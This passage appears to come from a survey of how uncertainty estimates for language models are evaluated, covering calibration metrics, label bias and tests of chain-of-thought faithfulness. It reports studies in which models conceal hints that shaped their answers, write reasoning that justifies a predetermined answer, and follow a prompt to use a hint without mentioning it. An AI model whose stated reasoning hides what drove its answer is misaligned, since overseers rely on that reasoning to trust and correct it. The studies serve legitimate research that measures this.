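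A language model can also judge whether the response's answer means the same as the reference answer, given the question. This handles differences in wording much better than a rule-based checker does. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of the answers that Gemini-2.0-Flash had judged right, while a model trained to compare answers accepted 78.7%. But a judge can give too much credit. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes OpenAI's o3 giving credit for a set of solutions that was only partly correct. A judge's verdict can also change with the prompt, or from one run to the next.

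None of these methods can correct an error in the reference itself, and Humanity's Last Exam contains a fair number of those.

### Scoring the confidences

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets six right, and gives these confidences:

| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

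AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 of them, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 5, and the other 3 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives

AUROC = (16 + ½ × 3) / 24 = 0.73

The treatment of ties can change the AUROC substantially. The formula in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) gives no credit for ties, which would lower this AUROC to 0.67. Ties are common with self-consistency, since ten samples allow only ten possible scores for an answer, and with verbalised confidence if a model gives only round numbers.

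Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures whether the numbers are right as probabilities. It sorts the answers into groups ("bins") with similar confidence, and compares each group's mean confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

Here n is the number of answers and n_b is the number in group b. With a split at 0.75, the upper group has six answers, with a mean confidence of 0.883 and an accuracy of 0.667, a gap of 0.217. The lower group has four answers, with a mean confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.5, a gap of 0.1. The weighted average of the two gaps is 0.17. The model is overconfident in both groups, and across all ten answers its mean confidence is 0.77 and its accuracy is 0.60.

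ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. If every distinct confidence value in the example had its own group, the ECE would be 0.25 instead of 0.17. But with one or two answers per group, most of that gap could easily be due to chance.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, calculated without grouping the answers. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.81 to the sum, and a right answer with the same confidence adds 0.01. The total for the ten answers is 2.365, so the Brier score is 0.24. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0.

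Selective accuracy is closer to how people might use a confidence score, keeping only the most confident answers and discarding the rest or sending them to an expert. In the example, the four most confident answers include one mistake, so their accuracy is 75%, compared with 60% for all ten. Keeping only the top two would give 100%.

Some researchers average the error rate over every possible cut-off, from keeping one answer to keeping them all, which gives the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). In the example, AURC is about 0.24 if ties are broken at random. Even a perfect ranking would get 0.11, because some cut-offs keep one or more of the four wrong answers. AURC therefore depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the confidence scores, which makes it a poor way to compare estimates across models.

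#### Why one measure is not enough

Imagine the model had given every answer a confidence of 0.6. Its accuracy is 0.60, so the ECE would be zero. But every pair would be a tie, so the AUROC would be 0.5, and the scores would be useless for choosing which answers to trust. The table compares this constant with the original confidences, and with a version that subtracts 0.17 from each of them while keeping the same two groups:

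| | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy of top four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidences | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 75% |
| Each lowered by 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 75% |
| Constant 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 | 60% on average |

Subtracting 0.17 improves the calibration but does not change the ranking, so the AUROC and the selective accuracy stay the same. The Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking, so it can hide a trade-off between them. The original confidences and the constant get almost the same Brier score because the original confidences' better ranking nearly offsets their overconfidence.

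A high AUROC doesn't guarantee calibration either. A model that gave every right answer a confidence of 0.02 and every wrong answer 0.01 would have an AUROC of 1 and an ECE of about 0.58.

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, prefer AUROC for estimates that aren't exact probabilities. If a model says that an answer is "very likely" right, the ECE can change depending on whether researchers convert this to 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, but the AUROC stays the same as long as the order of the estimates does. The same applies to scores that aren't probabilities, such as DeepConf's. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* rescales its scores to lie between 0 and 1 before computing ECE, so the result partly reflects the rescaling. But AUROC can't show whether answers rated "90% sure" are right nine times out of ten, so checking that requires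 a calibration measure.

#### Lucky guesses

Multiple-choice questions put a ceiling on AUROC, because some of the right answers are guesses. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, works out the ceiling for a model that either knows the answer or guesses at random. If the model's accuracy is a and the chance rate is c, it knows the answer to a share K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the questions. The best possible estimate ranks every known answer above every wrong one, but it can't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so those pairs contribute only half:

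ceiling = K/a + ½ (1 − K)c/a

Gemma-3-12B had an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. By this formula, 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses and the AUROC ceiling was 0.735. Its self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.605, which looks better against this ceiling than against a maximum of 1. The formula is an approximation because real models may rule out some options before guessing. Even so, an AUROC from a multiple-choice test isn't directly comparable with one from open-ended mathematics, where lucky guesses are rare.

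### How the labels can bias the score

In the example of ten answers, one wrong label can make a fairly useful estimate look close to worthless. ROUGE-L could reject one of the two right answers that had a confidence of 0.95 because the model wrote a full sentence. The AUROC would then drop from 0.73 to 0.56, the ECE would rise from 0.17 to 0.27, and the accuracy of the top four would fall from 75% to 50%.

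Errors like this would be tolerable if they affected all estimates equally. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when they do. Let a be the share of accepted answers that are truly right, and b the share of rejected answers that are truly wrong. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the confidence scores once we know whether an answer is truly right, their result simplifies to

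measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(a + b − 1)

Suppose every accepted answer is right, but 38.5% of the rejected ones are too, as in the audit of 226,000 answers. A true AUROC of 0.80 would then appear as 0.68, and a true AUROC of 0.70 as 0.62. Both estimates look worse than they are. With enough data, the better one still scores higher as long as the share of accepted answers that are right and the share of rejected answers that are wrong add up to more than 1.

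This reassurance doesn't hold if the labelling errors are related to the scores. Suppose a model answers the peaches problem correctly ten times, five times as "28" and five times as "Steven has 28 peaches", and ROUGE-L F1 marks the five sentences wrong. Because a sentence usually has a lower total probability than a single number, sequence probability would seem to predict the "wrong" answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC close to 1, even though all ten answers are right.

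Santilli and colleagues prove that AUROC rankings are distorted when errors in the correctness labels are correlated with the uncertainty estimate, which they call a mutual bias. If wrong answers with high confidence tend to be labeled right, or right answers with low confidence tend to be labeled wrong, the measured AUROC is too high. If the errors follow the opposite pattern, it is too low. The size of the distortion varies between estimates, so a worse estimate can rank above a better one. Collecting more answers doesn't reduce the bias.

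#### Testing the labels

The proof doesn't establish how large the distortion is in practice, so Santilli and colleagues also ran experiments. They asked four models with about 7 billion parameters to answer questions from four datasets in one short sentence. They then scored eight uncertainty methods using seven ways of labelling the answers, including word overlap, embedding similarity, and language models as judges. Changing the labelling method changed which uncertainty methods scored highest.

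Answer length explained much of the change. Santilli and colleagues included a baseline that counted the words or characters in an answer and treated longer answers as less certain. This baseline was competitive with proper uncertainty methods under the overlap and embedding labels, but ranked last when language models judged the answers.

To find out which labels were reliable, they had four people assess each of 450 answers. The language-model judges agreed best with people, followed by ROUGE-L recall. Overlap F1 and embedding similarity agreed poorly at many of the thresholds used in earlier papers, and the best threshold varied by dataset. This is strong evidence against using those two measures to label short factual answers. However, the experiments didn't include long chains of thought, and the people assessed answers from only one of the models.

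Santilli and colleagues recommend using language models as judges, but only after checking them against human judgments on the task in question. They also warn against using the same model as the judge and as part of the uncertainty method, because its mistakes could then affect both the correctness labels and the uncertainty scores. This is the concern with ChainUQ's HotpotQA results. A subtler version of the problem could occur with verbalised confidence, if a confident writing style accompanies high confidence scores and also makes the judge more likely to mark an answer correct.

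#### Choosing a favourable label

Ielanskyi and colleagues asked how much a researcher could improve a method's ranking by choosing how answers are labeled right or wrong. They compared 14 uncertainty methods and simple baselines on question-answering datasets. For each one, they searched for the correctness label that gave it the best results and counted how often it then ranked in the top three. They used an average over several language-model judges as the reference.

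| Method | In the top three, reference label | In the top three, most favourable label |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity (based on the average log-probability per token) | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Probability of the most likely response | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |

Thirteen of the 14 gained something. The search was deliberate, and it doesn't show that anyone has published results obtained this way. But a researcher who tries several thresholds and keeps the one whose results look most sensible could get part of the same gain unintentionally.

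Using a language-model judge narrows the choice, but there are still several models and prompts to pick from. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC could reach 0.04, a margin of about ±0.08, which is as large as many of the differences between methods. They suggest computing the AUROC with each of several judges and averaging the results. Using four judges cut the standard deviation roughly in half, and adding more than about ten had little benefit. The average would still contain any bias that all the judges share.

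They also suggest using tasks where a program can verify the answer exactly, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. This avoids disputes about wording, but it changes the task. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that different tasks favour different uncertainty methods, so a method that does well on code may not do well on factual questions.

### Length and long chains of thought

Length is a bigger concern with reasoning models because their responses vary so much in size. In Althoubi's experiments, Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on used an average of 5,251 tokens on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and 16,058 on AIME. Many uncertainty scores, such as products and minimums of token probabilities, change with length because of how they are calculated. If wrong answers also tend to come from longer responses, such a score can have a good AUROC even if it contains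 no information about the reasoning beyond its length.

One way length can become linked to the correctness label is through an artefact that Santilli and colleagues found, where the labelling method penalises long text. For example, if the reference were "28", applying ROUGE-L F1 to a whole chain of 2,000 words would mark almost every answer wrong. Researchers can mostly prevent this by extracting the final answer and comparing only that with the reference. Althoubi did so, and points out that comparing two numbers or two option letters cannot favour shorter chains.

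Some of the artefact can recur when the grader finds no usable answer. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, Gemma-3-12B sometimes gave a computed value instead of an option letter, and Althoubi's grader counted these responses as wrong. They made up 5% of the total and tended to be longer.

Chains that reach the token limit cause a similar problem. On AIME, between 8% and 11% of the reasoning models' responses hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, compared with less than 1% on MATH-500. Most of the responses that hit the limit had no final answer. If they are counted as wrong, length appears to predict errors that the limit may have caused. Excluding them avoids this but also removes some of the hardest cases, so a study should report how many there were.

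Hard problems tend to produce both longer chains and more mistakes, so a long chain suggests a mistake even when the labels are perfect. Devic and colleagues tested six reasoning models on ten datasets and found that chain length had an average AUROC within two or three points (on a scale of 100) of that of verbalised confidence. They attributed this to reasoning training, because length was much less informative in the models before that training.

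Althoubi disagrees about the cause. On MATH-500, length predicted right answers about equally well in models with and without reasoning training, and the highest AUROC, 0.929, came from Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training. The kind of question mattered more. Length had an AUROC between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, but between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. In *Pinocchio* (2026), length's AUROC was only about 0.57. Because the results vary this much, the length baseline has to be measured again on each dataset.

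Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, show how much correcting for length can change a comparison. They tested three reasoning models on four benchmarks, sorted the responses into ten groups by token count, and computed the AUROC within each group. The AUROC of length alone fell from 0.686 to 0.524, as expected when the responses being compared are similarly long. *UMAS* (2026) used four groups and reports a similar drop, from 0.663 to 0.560, for systems in which several language models work together.

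The correction also moved DeepConf from slightly behind TokUR to clearly ahead. TokUR, which makes small random changes to a model's weights and measures how its token probabilities change, fell from 0.696 to about 0.60, while DeepConf fell only from 0.678 to about 0.66. DeepConf also did better here than in Mallappa's study after correcting for length, perhaps because Braun and colleagues used models many times larger. The two studies may also have used different versions of DeepConf and different types of correction.

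Whether to correct for length depends on the purpose. If the goal is only to catch wrong answers, length is a legitimate signal that takes no extra computation, so the uncorrected AUROC is the right measure. The correction can also be too strict, because it removes real information about difficulty along with the artefacts. But showing that a score detects something in the reasoning requires the corrected AUROC, or at least a comparison with length alone.

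Althoubi's results for hedging words illustrate the risk of not correcting for length. Qwen3-8B's longer reasoning chains contained more words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps". The count of these words, which seems like a direct measure of doubt, had an AUROC of 0.807 on MATH-500 before a correction for length and 0.474 after it.

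## Do faithful chains of thought lead to right answers more often?

Researchers can't tell whether a chain of thought is faithful just by reading it, so they test for faithfulness indirectly. They can alter the chain and check whether the answer changes, plant a hint in the question and check whether the chain mentions it, or have experts look for signs that the reasoning isn't genuine. Whether faithful chains lead to right answers more often depends on the test. They did so considerably more often when experts judged the chains, but with other tests, researchers found no consistent link or found that faithful chains led to right answers less often.

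### Early answering and inserted mistakes

Early answering cuts a chain of thought short and asks the model for its answer immediately. For the chain "Steven has 11 more than Jake. 17 + 11 = 28. Steven has 28.", an experimenter can show the model none of the sentences, the first one, the first two, or all three, and ask for the answer each time. If the model answers 6, 6, 28 and 28, the second sentence changed its answer. If it answers 28 every time, the chain had no effect and may only justify a conclusion the model had already reached.

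Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran this test on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They plotted the share of answers that already matched the final answer against the share of the chain shown, and measured the area above the curve. The area is 0 if the answer never changes, and 0.5 in the example that goes from 6 to 28.

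They also inserted mistakes. A second model rewrote one sentence of the chain so that it contained an error, and the original model continued from there. One question said that 30% of a population own a TV and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The original chain multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2%. With 24% changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. In the table, higher scores mean that the answer depended more on the chain:

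| Question set | Early answering | Inserted mistakes | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
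| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model relied most on its chains where it was least accurate. Across the eight sets of questions, the rank correlation between the early-answering score and accuracy with a chain is −0.92, probably because a model rarely needs a chain for questions it can already answer. Writing a chain raised accuracy on AQuA by 15 percentage points, so relying on the chain didn't cause the mistakes. The comparison is between sets of questions, so it doesn't show whether answers that depend on their chains are wrong more often within a set.

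Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that a chain can accurately describe how the model reached its answer even if it has no effect on that answer. A model that can add 17 and 11 without writing anything down would answer 28 wherever its chain was cut off, and "17 + 11 = 28" would describe what it did quite well. If cutting the chain does change the answer, the model used the text, though not necessarily in the way a reader would. Lanham and colleagues also tested two other ways the text might help. Replacing the chain with rows of dots brought no gain in accuracy, which suggests that extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit. Paraphrasing the chain left accuracy about the same, so the benefit probably didn't come from information hidden in the exact wording.

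#### Is the test measuring accuracy?

Larger models seemed to depend less on their chains. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) tested whether this holds for other model families, including Llama 2. It compared each model's answers with the full chain and with no chain, which is the simplest version of early answering, and treated a high share of matches as a sign of unfaithfulness.

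This version has a flaw, because a weak model with a preference for option A may choose it both times. Bentham and colleagues therefore divided the share of matches by a second share, which shows how often the model picks the same letter when it answers without a chain and someone has shuffled the options:

normalised unfaithfulness = (same answer with and without a chain) / (same letter before and after shuffling)

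Normalised unfaithfulness rose with accuracy across models and question sets. A straight line accounted for 74% of the variation (R² = 0.74), compared with only 2.5% before normalisation (R² = 0.025). Bentham and colleagues reject the idea that a more accurate model must be less faithful, and advise against using the rate of changed answers to measure faithfulness.

Some of the correlation follows from the normalisation itself. Here is what the formula gives for four imaginary models on questions with four options:

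| Model | Same answer with and without a chain | Same letter after shuffling | Normalised unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, with or without a chain | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Right with a chain, guesses without one | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Always chooses A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Always guesses at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

Shuffling moves the right option to a different letter three times out of four, so a model that answers correctly without a chain gets a small denominator and a high score, whether or not its chains describe how it works. Bentham and colleagues suggest that capable models may hold in their weights the information that a chain spells out, which would make the chain unnecessary but not false.

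Question difficulty may confound any check of an uncertainty estimate that uses early answering, as some studies of explanation uncertainty do. Hard questions tend to make a model both less certain and more dependent on its chain of thought, so the estimate could correlate with early-answering results even if it contains no information about faithfulness.

### Undisclosed hints

Another approach is to add a known influence to the prompt and check whether the model's chain of thought mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples in which the right option was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and didn't mention it.

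*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models, most of which have public weights. The hints included a statement that a Stanford professor thought a particular option was right and a tag containing a supposed answer key. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times. The chains acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest.

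DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, an updated model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference. Measured faithfulness also depends on how the chains are judged. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 69.7% of all cases as faithful, based on whether the chain presented the hint as a basis for the answer. A second method classified 82.6% as faithful. It accepted any chain with a matching key phrase and sent only the rest to three other models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models by the first method, with 68.3%, and first by the second, with 98.9%.

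These rates can't show whether faithful chains lead to right answers more often. Every hint pointed to a wrong option, so all 10,276 answers were wrong, whether or not the chain was faithful. Hints that pointed to the right option would produce right answers, some of them with unfaithful chains. Young cites Cornish and Rogers's study of logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the helpful hints led to right answers, most of the faithful chains in that experiment came with wrong answers. The relation between faithfulness and correctness in a hint test depends heavily on which hints the experimenter chooses.

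Comparing whole models partly avoids this problem, since Young also measured each model's accuracy without hints. The more accurate models tended to acknowledge hints more often, with a rank correlation of 0.76 using Claude's judgements and 0.73 using the other procedure. But 12 models are a small sample, and each model's rate comes from a different set of questions, those on which the hint worked. Early answering suggests the opposite relationship, because larger and more accurate models change their answers less.

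#### Unfaithful chains without planted hints

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithfulness without adding hints. They gave 15 models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered No to the first question 198 times out of 200, and one of its chains included the fact that the two places are in different hemispheres. It also wrongly answered No to the second question 126 times out of 200, and one of those chains included the claim that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

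Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its mistakes matched a general leaning towards Yes or No on questions of that type. The share of the 4,834 pairs flagged ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini.

A model that gets both questions right can't be flagged, so the measure depends partly on accuracy. But accuracy doesn't fully explain the differences between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking had a flagged share of 1.84%, while a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with about the same accuracy had one of 0.45%.

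Within a flagged pair, correctness may be no evidence of faithfulness. Suppose a model answers No ten times to each question because it leans towards No. Half of its answers are right, but the same unstated leaning produced all of them, so the chains behind the right answers are as unfaithful as the others. Arcuschin and colleagues caution that the order of the names might instead affect which facts the model recalls, in which case each chain could be faithful. However, they used probes and found that the model's activations partly encoded the leaning before the reasoning began, which supports the first explanation.

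### Expert labels

Comparing faithfulness with correctness one answer at a time requires a faithfulness label for every chain. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label over 1,000 chains that four models wrote for questions on logic, algebra, common misconceptions and biomedicine. The experts first worked separately, then discussed the cases where they disagreed or felt unsure, and discarded any they couldn't resolve. The labels and the answer key together give these counts:

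| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 | 52% |

Faithful chains led to the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% for unfaithful ones. The association is clear but has many exceptions, since 374 of the 1,183 chains (32%) were either unfaithful with a right answer or faithful with a wrong one.

Suppose an uncertainty estimate detected unfaithfulness perfectly, giving every faithful chain a confidence of 1 and every unfaithful chain 0. To find out how well it would predict right answers, pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random. The right one gets the higher confidence if its chain is faithful and the other chain is not, which has a probability of 0.766 × 0.519 = 0.398. The two tie with a probability of 0.490, and ties count half:

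AUROC = 0.398 + ½ × 0.490 = 0.64

A real estimate would make some mistakes about faithfulness. If it contains no other information about whether the answer is right, its AUROC for correctness is

0.5 + (AUROC for faithfulness − 0.5) × (0.519 − 0.234)

where the last bracket is the difference between the shares of unfaithful chains behind wrong and right answers. An estimate with an AUROC of 0.80 for faithfulness would have only 0.59 for correctness. A researcher who had nothing but an answer key might well discard it, especially since Althoubi found AUROCs of up to 0.80 for chain length alone on multiple-choice questions. The arithmetic also works in reverse. An estimate that predicted right answers perfectly, but contained no other information about faithfulness, would have an AUROC of 0.64 for detecting faithful chains.

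Even 0.64 may overstate the link, because the counts pool four models and four sets of questions. Two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 141 of the 204 unfaithful chains with wrong answers. An estimate that only distinguished between models could therefore capture part of the association. The link can also reverse between models. On the algebra questions, Qwen was more accurate than Llama (88.6% against 75.3%), but a larger share of its chains were unfaithful (26.0% against 22.0%).

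#### What did the experts label?

The experts saw only text, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation applies here. Shen and colleagues accept that the model's internal reasoning can't be observed, so they had the experts look for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as discussing only the evidence for the chosen option and expressing confidence without giving reasons.

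Many of the signs of unfaithfulness are flaws in logic. The experts put 58% of the unfaithful chains in a category for skipped steps, unexplained reversals and irrelevant reasons, and 42% in one for reasoning written to justify a predetermined answer. Under their instructions, a chain with mistakes could still be faithful, but a skipped or irrelevant step is also a failure of step validity, which is likely to accompany wrong answers. If most of the chains in the first category had wrong answers, the link between correctness and predetermined answers would be weaker than 0.64, and might be absent.

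Individual labels can also be debatable. One question was what "coma" originally stood for. The model wrote that the word comes from a Greek word for deep sleep, concluded that it didn't originally stand for anything, and chose the right option. The experts labelled this chain unfaithful, saying it overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation, but the conclusion seems to follow from the Greek origin.

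Shen and colleagues also compared the experts' labels with automatic tests. They used F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged chains that the experts had labelled unfaithful) and recall (the share of chains labelled unfaithful that the test flagged). Across the 16 combinations of model and question set, early answering had F1 scores from 0.107 to 0.632 and averaged 0.41, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. A language model that checked individual steps for errors averaged 0.55, and one that judged the faithfulness of the whole chain averaged 0.62.

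The step checker may do better than early answering because the labels partly record the quality of the reasoning. Early answering may also be a poor test of single chains, since it can't detect when a model uses its chain but leaves out something else that influenced its answer. The disagreement shows that the two methods measure different things, but not which is closer to measuring faithfulness.

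### Dependence on steps that the answer doesn't need

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* describes a measure that doesn't rely on experts' impressions. A capable language model first reads the chain and draws a graph showing which earlier steps each step follows from. In the peaches problem, the answer 28 follows from the step "17 + 11 = 28". The measure then compares the original model's predictions of the answer when given the question alone, the question and the supporting steps, and the whole chain.

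Let D₂ be the amount by which the supporting steps change the prediction, and D₁ the further change from adding the rest of the chain. Then

unfaithfulness of the answer = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

If D₂ is 0.38 and D₁ is 0.02, the unfaithfulness is 0.05. A high value means the answer depended heavily on steps that, judging by the text, it didn't need. Adding up the values for every step gives a value for the whole chain.

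One experiment tested whether the measure responds to a known hidden influence. Qwen3-30B received a prompt saying that an expert had endorsed its original answer, and that it could use this information but must not mention it. The average unfaithfulness of the answer rose on all three datasets, as expected, though the values remained small. It went from 0.031 to 0.050 on MATH (competition problems), from 0.029 to 0.062 on the harder Omni-MATH-2, and from 0.055 to 0.077 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

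This is the measure that rose with the entropy of the answer for every model and dataset but had no consistent link with correctness. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B. The last two columns convert the reported differences between right and wrong answers into AUROCs, where a value above 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to have higher unfaithfulness:

| Question set | Correlation of answer's unfaithfulness with entropy | AUROC, answer's unfaithfulness | AUROC, whole chain's unfaithfulness |
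|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.644 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | 0.796 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.595 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

Unfaithfulness correlated most strongly with entropy on Omni-MATH-2, where it was slightly lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Its link with correctness also changed direction between mathematics and multi-fact questions, and the change for the answer was the opposite of the change for the whole chain.

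Part of the correlation with entropy may be built into the calculation, because both numbers come from the model's probabilities for the same answer tokens. The correlation weakened for steps further from the answer and sometimes became negative, so entropy isn't a general detector of unfaithful steps. The measure also depends on the language model that draws the graph, although *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* reports similar conclusions when other models draw it.

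D₂, the effect of the supporting steps, predicted Qwen3-30B's wrong answers better than unfaithfulness did, with AUROCs of 0.76, 0.63 and 0.71. The model drew more on its stated reasoning when it was wrong. Lanham and colleagues' results fit this pattern, and difficulty could explain both, because the written steps change the prediction more when the model can't guess the answer from the question. The link between D₂ and wrong answers was weaker in the other models.

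### Whether the wording matches the model's confidence

Researchers also use "faithful" for a different property, which is whether a model sounds as confident as it is. The reasons that led to the answer don't come into it. Gani and colleagues call this faithful calibration and measure it step by step. If D is how decisive a step sounds and C is an estimate of the model's internal confidence in it, both from 0 to 1, the step's score is

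1 − |D − C|

Suppose a model writes "Steven must have 28" with a decisiveness of 0.95 and an internal confidence of 0.90. The score is 0.95. If it writes "Steven must have 6" with the same two values, the score is still 0.95, because the formula doesn't include correctness.

The results show the same separation. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small reasoning model, solved 63% of problems from AIME, the mathematics competition, but only 6% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Gani and colleagues scored its chains with three estimates of internal confidence:

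| Estimate of internal confidence | AIME (63% right) | Humanity's Last Exam (6% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Confidence Chain (hidden states) | 0.788 | 0.760 |
| DeepConf (token probabilities) | 0.788 | 0.785 |
| Resampling each step | 0.661 | 0.651 |

The scores hardly changed because the decisiveness of the model's wording and its internal confidence fell by similar amounts. Average decisiveness fell from 0.83 on AIME to 0.68 on Humanity's Last Exam, and DeepConf's confidence estimate fell from 0.91 to 0.73. Accuracy fell much further, so the model still sounded fairly sure of itself on questions that it almost always got wrong.

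Prompts that asked the models to express their uncertainty faithfully, or told them that they had good insight into it, raised accuracy but left the average faithfulness scores about the same.

Additional training on long reasoning chains made models sound more hesitant without making them less confident internally. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, a Qwen2.5 model's decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while its internal confidence, estimated from hidden states, stayed at about 0.92. Its faithfulness score dropped from 0.88 to 0.64. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" may therefore reflect a style the model learned in training more than doubt about its reasoning steps.

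All these results depend on the estimate of internal confidence, and the three estimates differ for the same chains. Across whole chains, decisiveness had an average rank correlation of 0.63 with DeepConf's estimate but only 0.10 with the one from resampling. DeepConf's estimate may follow the wording more closely simply because it is calculated from the probabilities of the words in the chain. Its values also have no natural upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divide them by 8 and cap them at 1 to make them comparable with decisiveness, and a different divisor would change the scores.

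The methods also rank the two models differently on faithfulness. Averaged over five sets of questions, DeepSeek-R1-8B scored higher than the larger QwQ-32B under Recurrent Confidence Chain (0.771 against 0.734) and DeepConf (0.784 against 0.759), but lower under resampling (0.660 against 0.674). QwQ-32B was more accurate on all five sets.

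## Do explanations vary more when the answer is wrong?

A model's explanations might vary more across attempts when it is guessing than when it has worked the problem out. Two groups have built uncertainty estimates on this idea. Tanneru and colleagues compare explanations step by step, while Da, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, first turn each explanation into a graph. Both groups report that less uncertain explanations are more faithful. Tanneru and colleagues also report that explanations are less uncertain when the answer is right, but their appendix gives this claim only limited support.

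### Comparing explanations step by step

Tanneru and colleagues collect several explanations for each question in two ways. In sample probing, InstructGPT rewords the question ten times and the model under test explains its answer to each version. The rewordings are mild, such as changing "have" to "possess" in "How many peaches does Steven have?" In model probing, the model answers the original question five times at a temperature of 1, a setting that adds randomness to its choice of words.

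An entailment model then compares the steps of two explanations, and two steps match if each entails the other. For explanations A and B, with N_A and N_B steps,

agreement = (steps of A with a match in B + steps of B with a match in A) / (N_A + N_B)

The score for an explanation is its average agreement with the ten reworded or five resampled ones. Suppose the original explanation is "Jake has 11 fewer peaches than Steven. Jake has 17 peaches. Steven has 17 + 11 = 28 peaches." Here is how it would compare with three others:

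| Other explanation | Answer | Original steps matched | Other steps matched | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steven has 11 more peaches than Jake. Steven has 17 + 11 = 28 peaches. | Right | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.80 |
| Jake has 11 fewer peaches than Steven. Jake has 17 peaches. Steven has 17 − 11 = 6 peaches. | Wrong | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Steven has 17 + 11 = 28 peaches. | Right | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0.50 |

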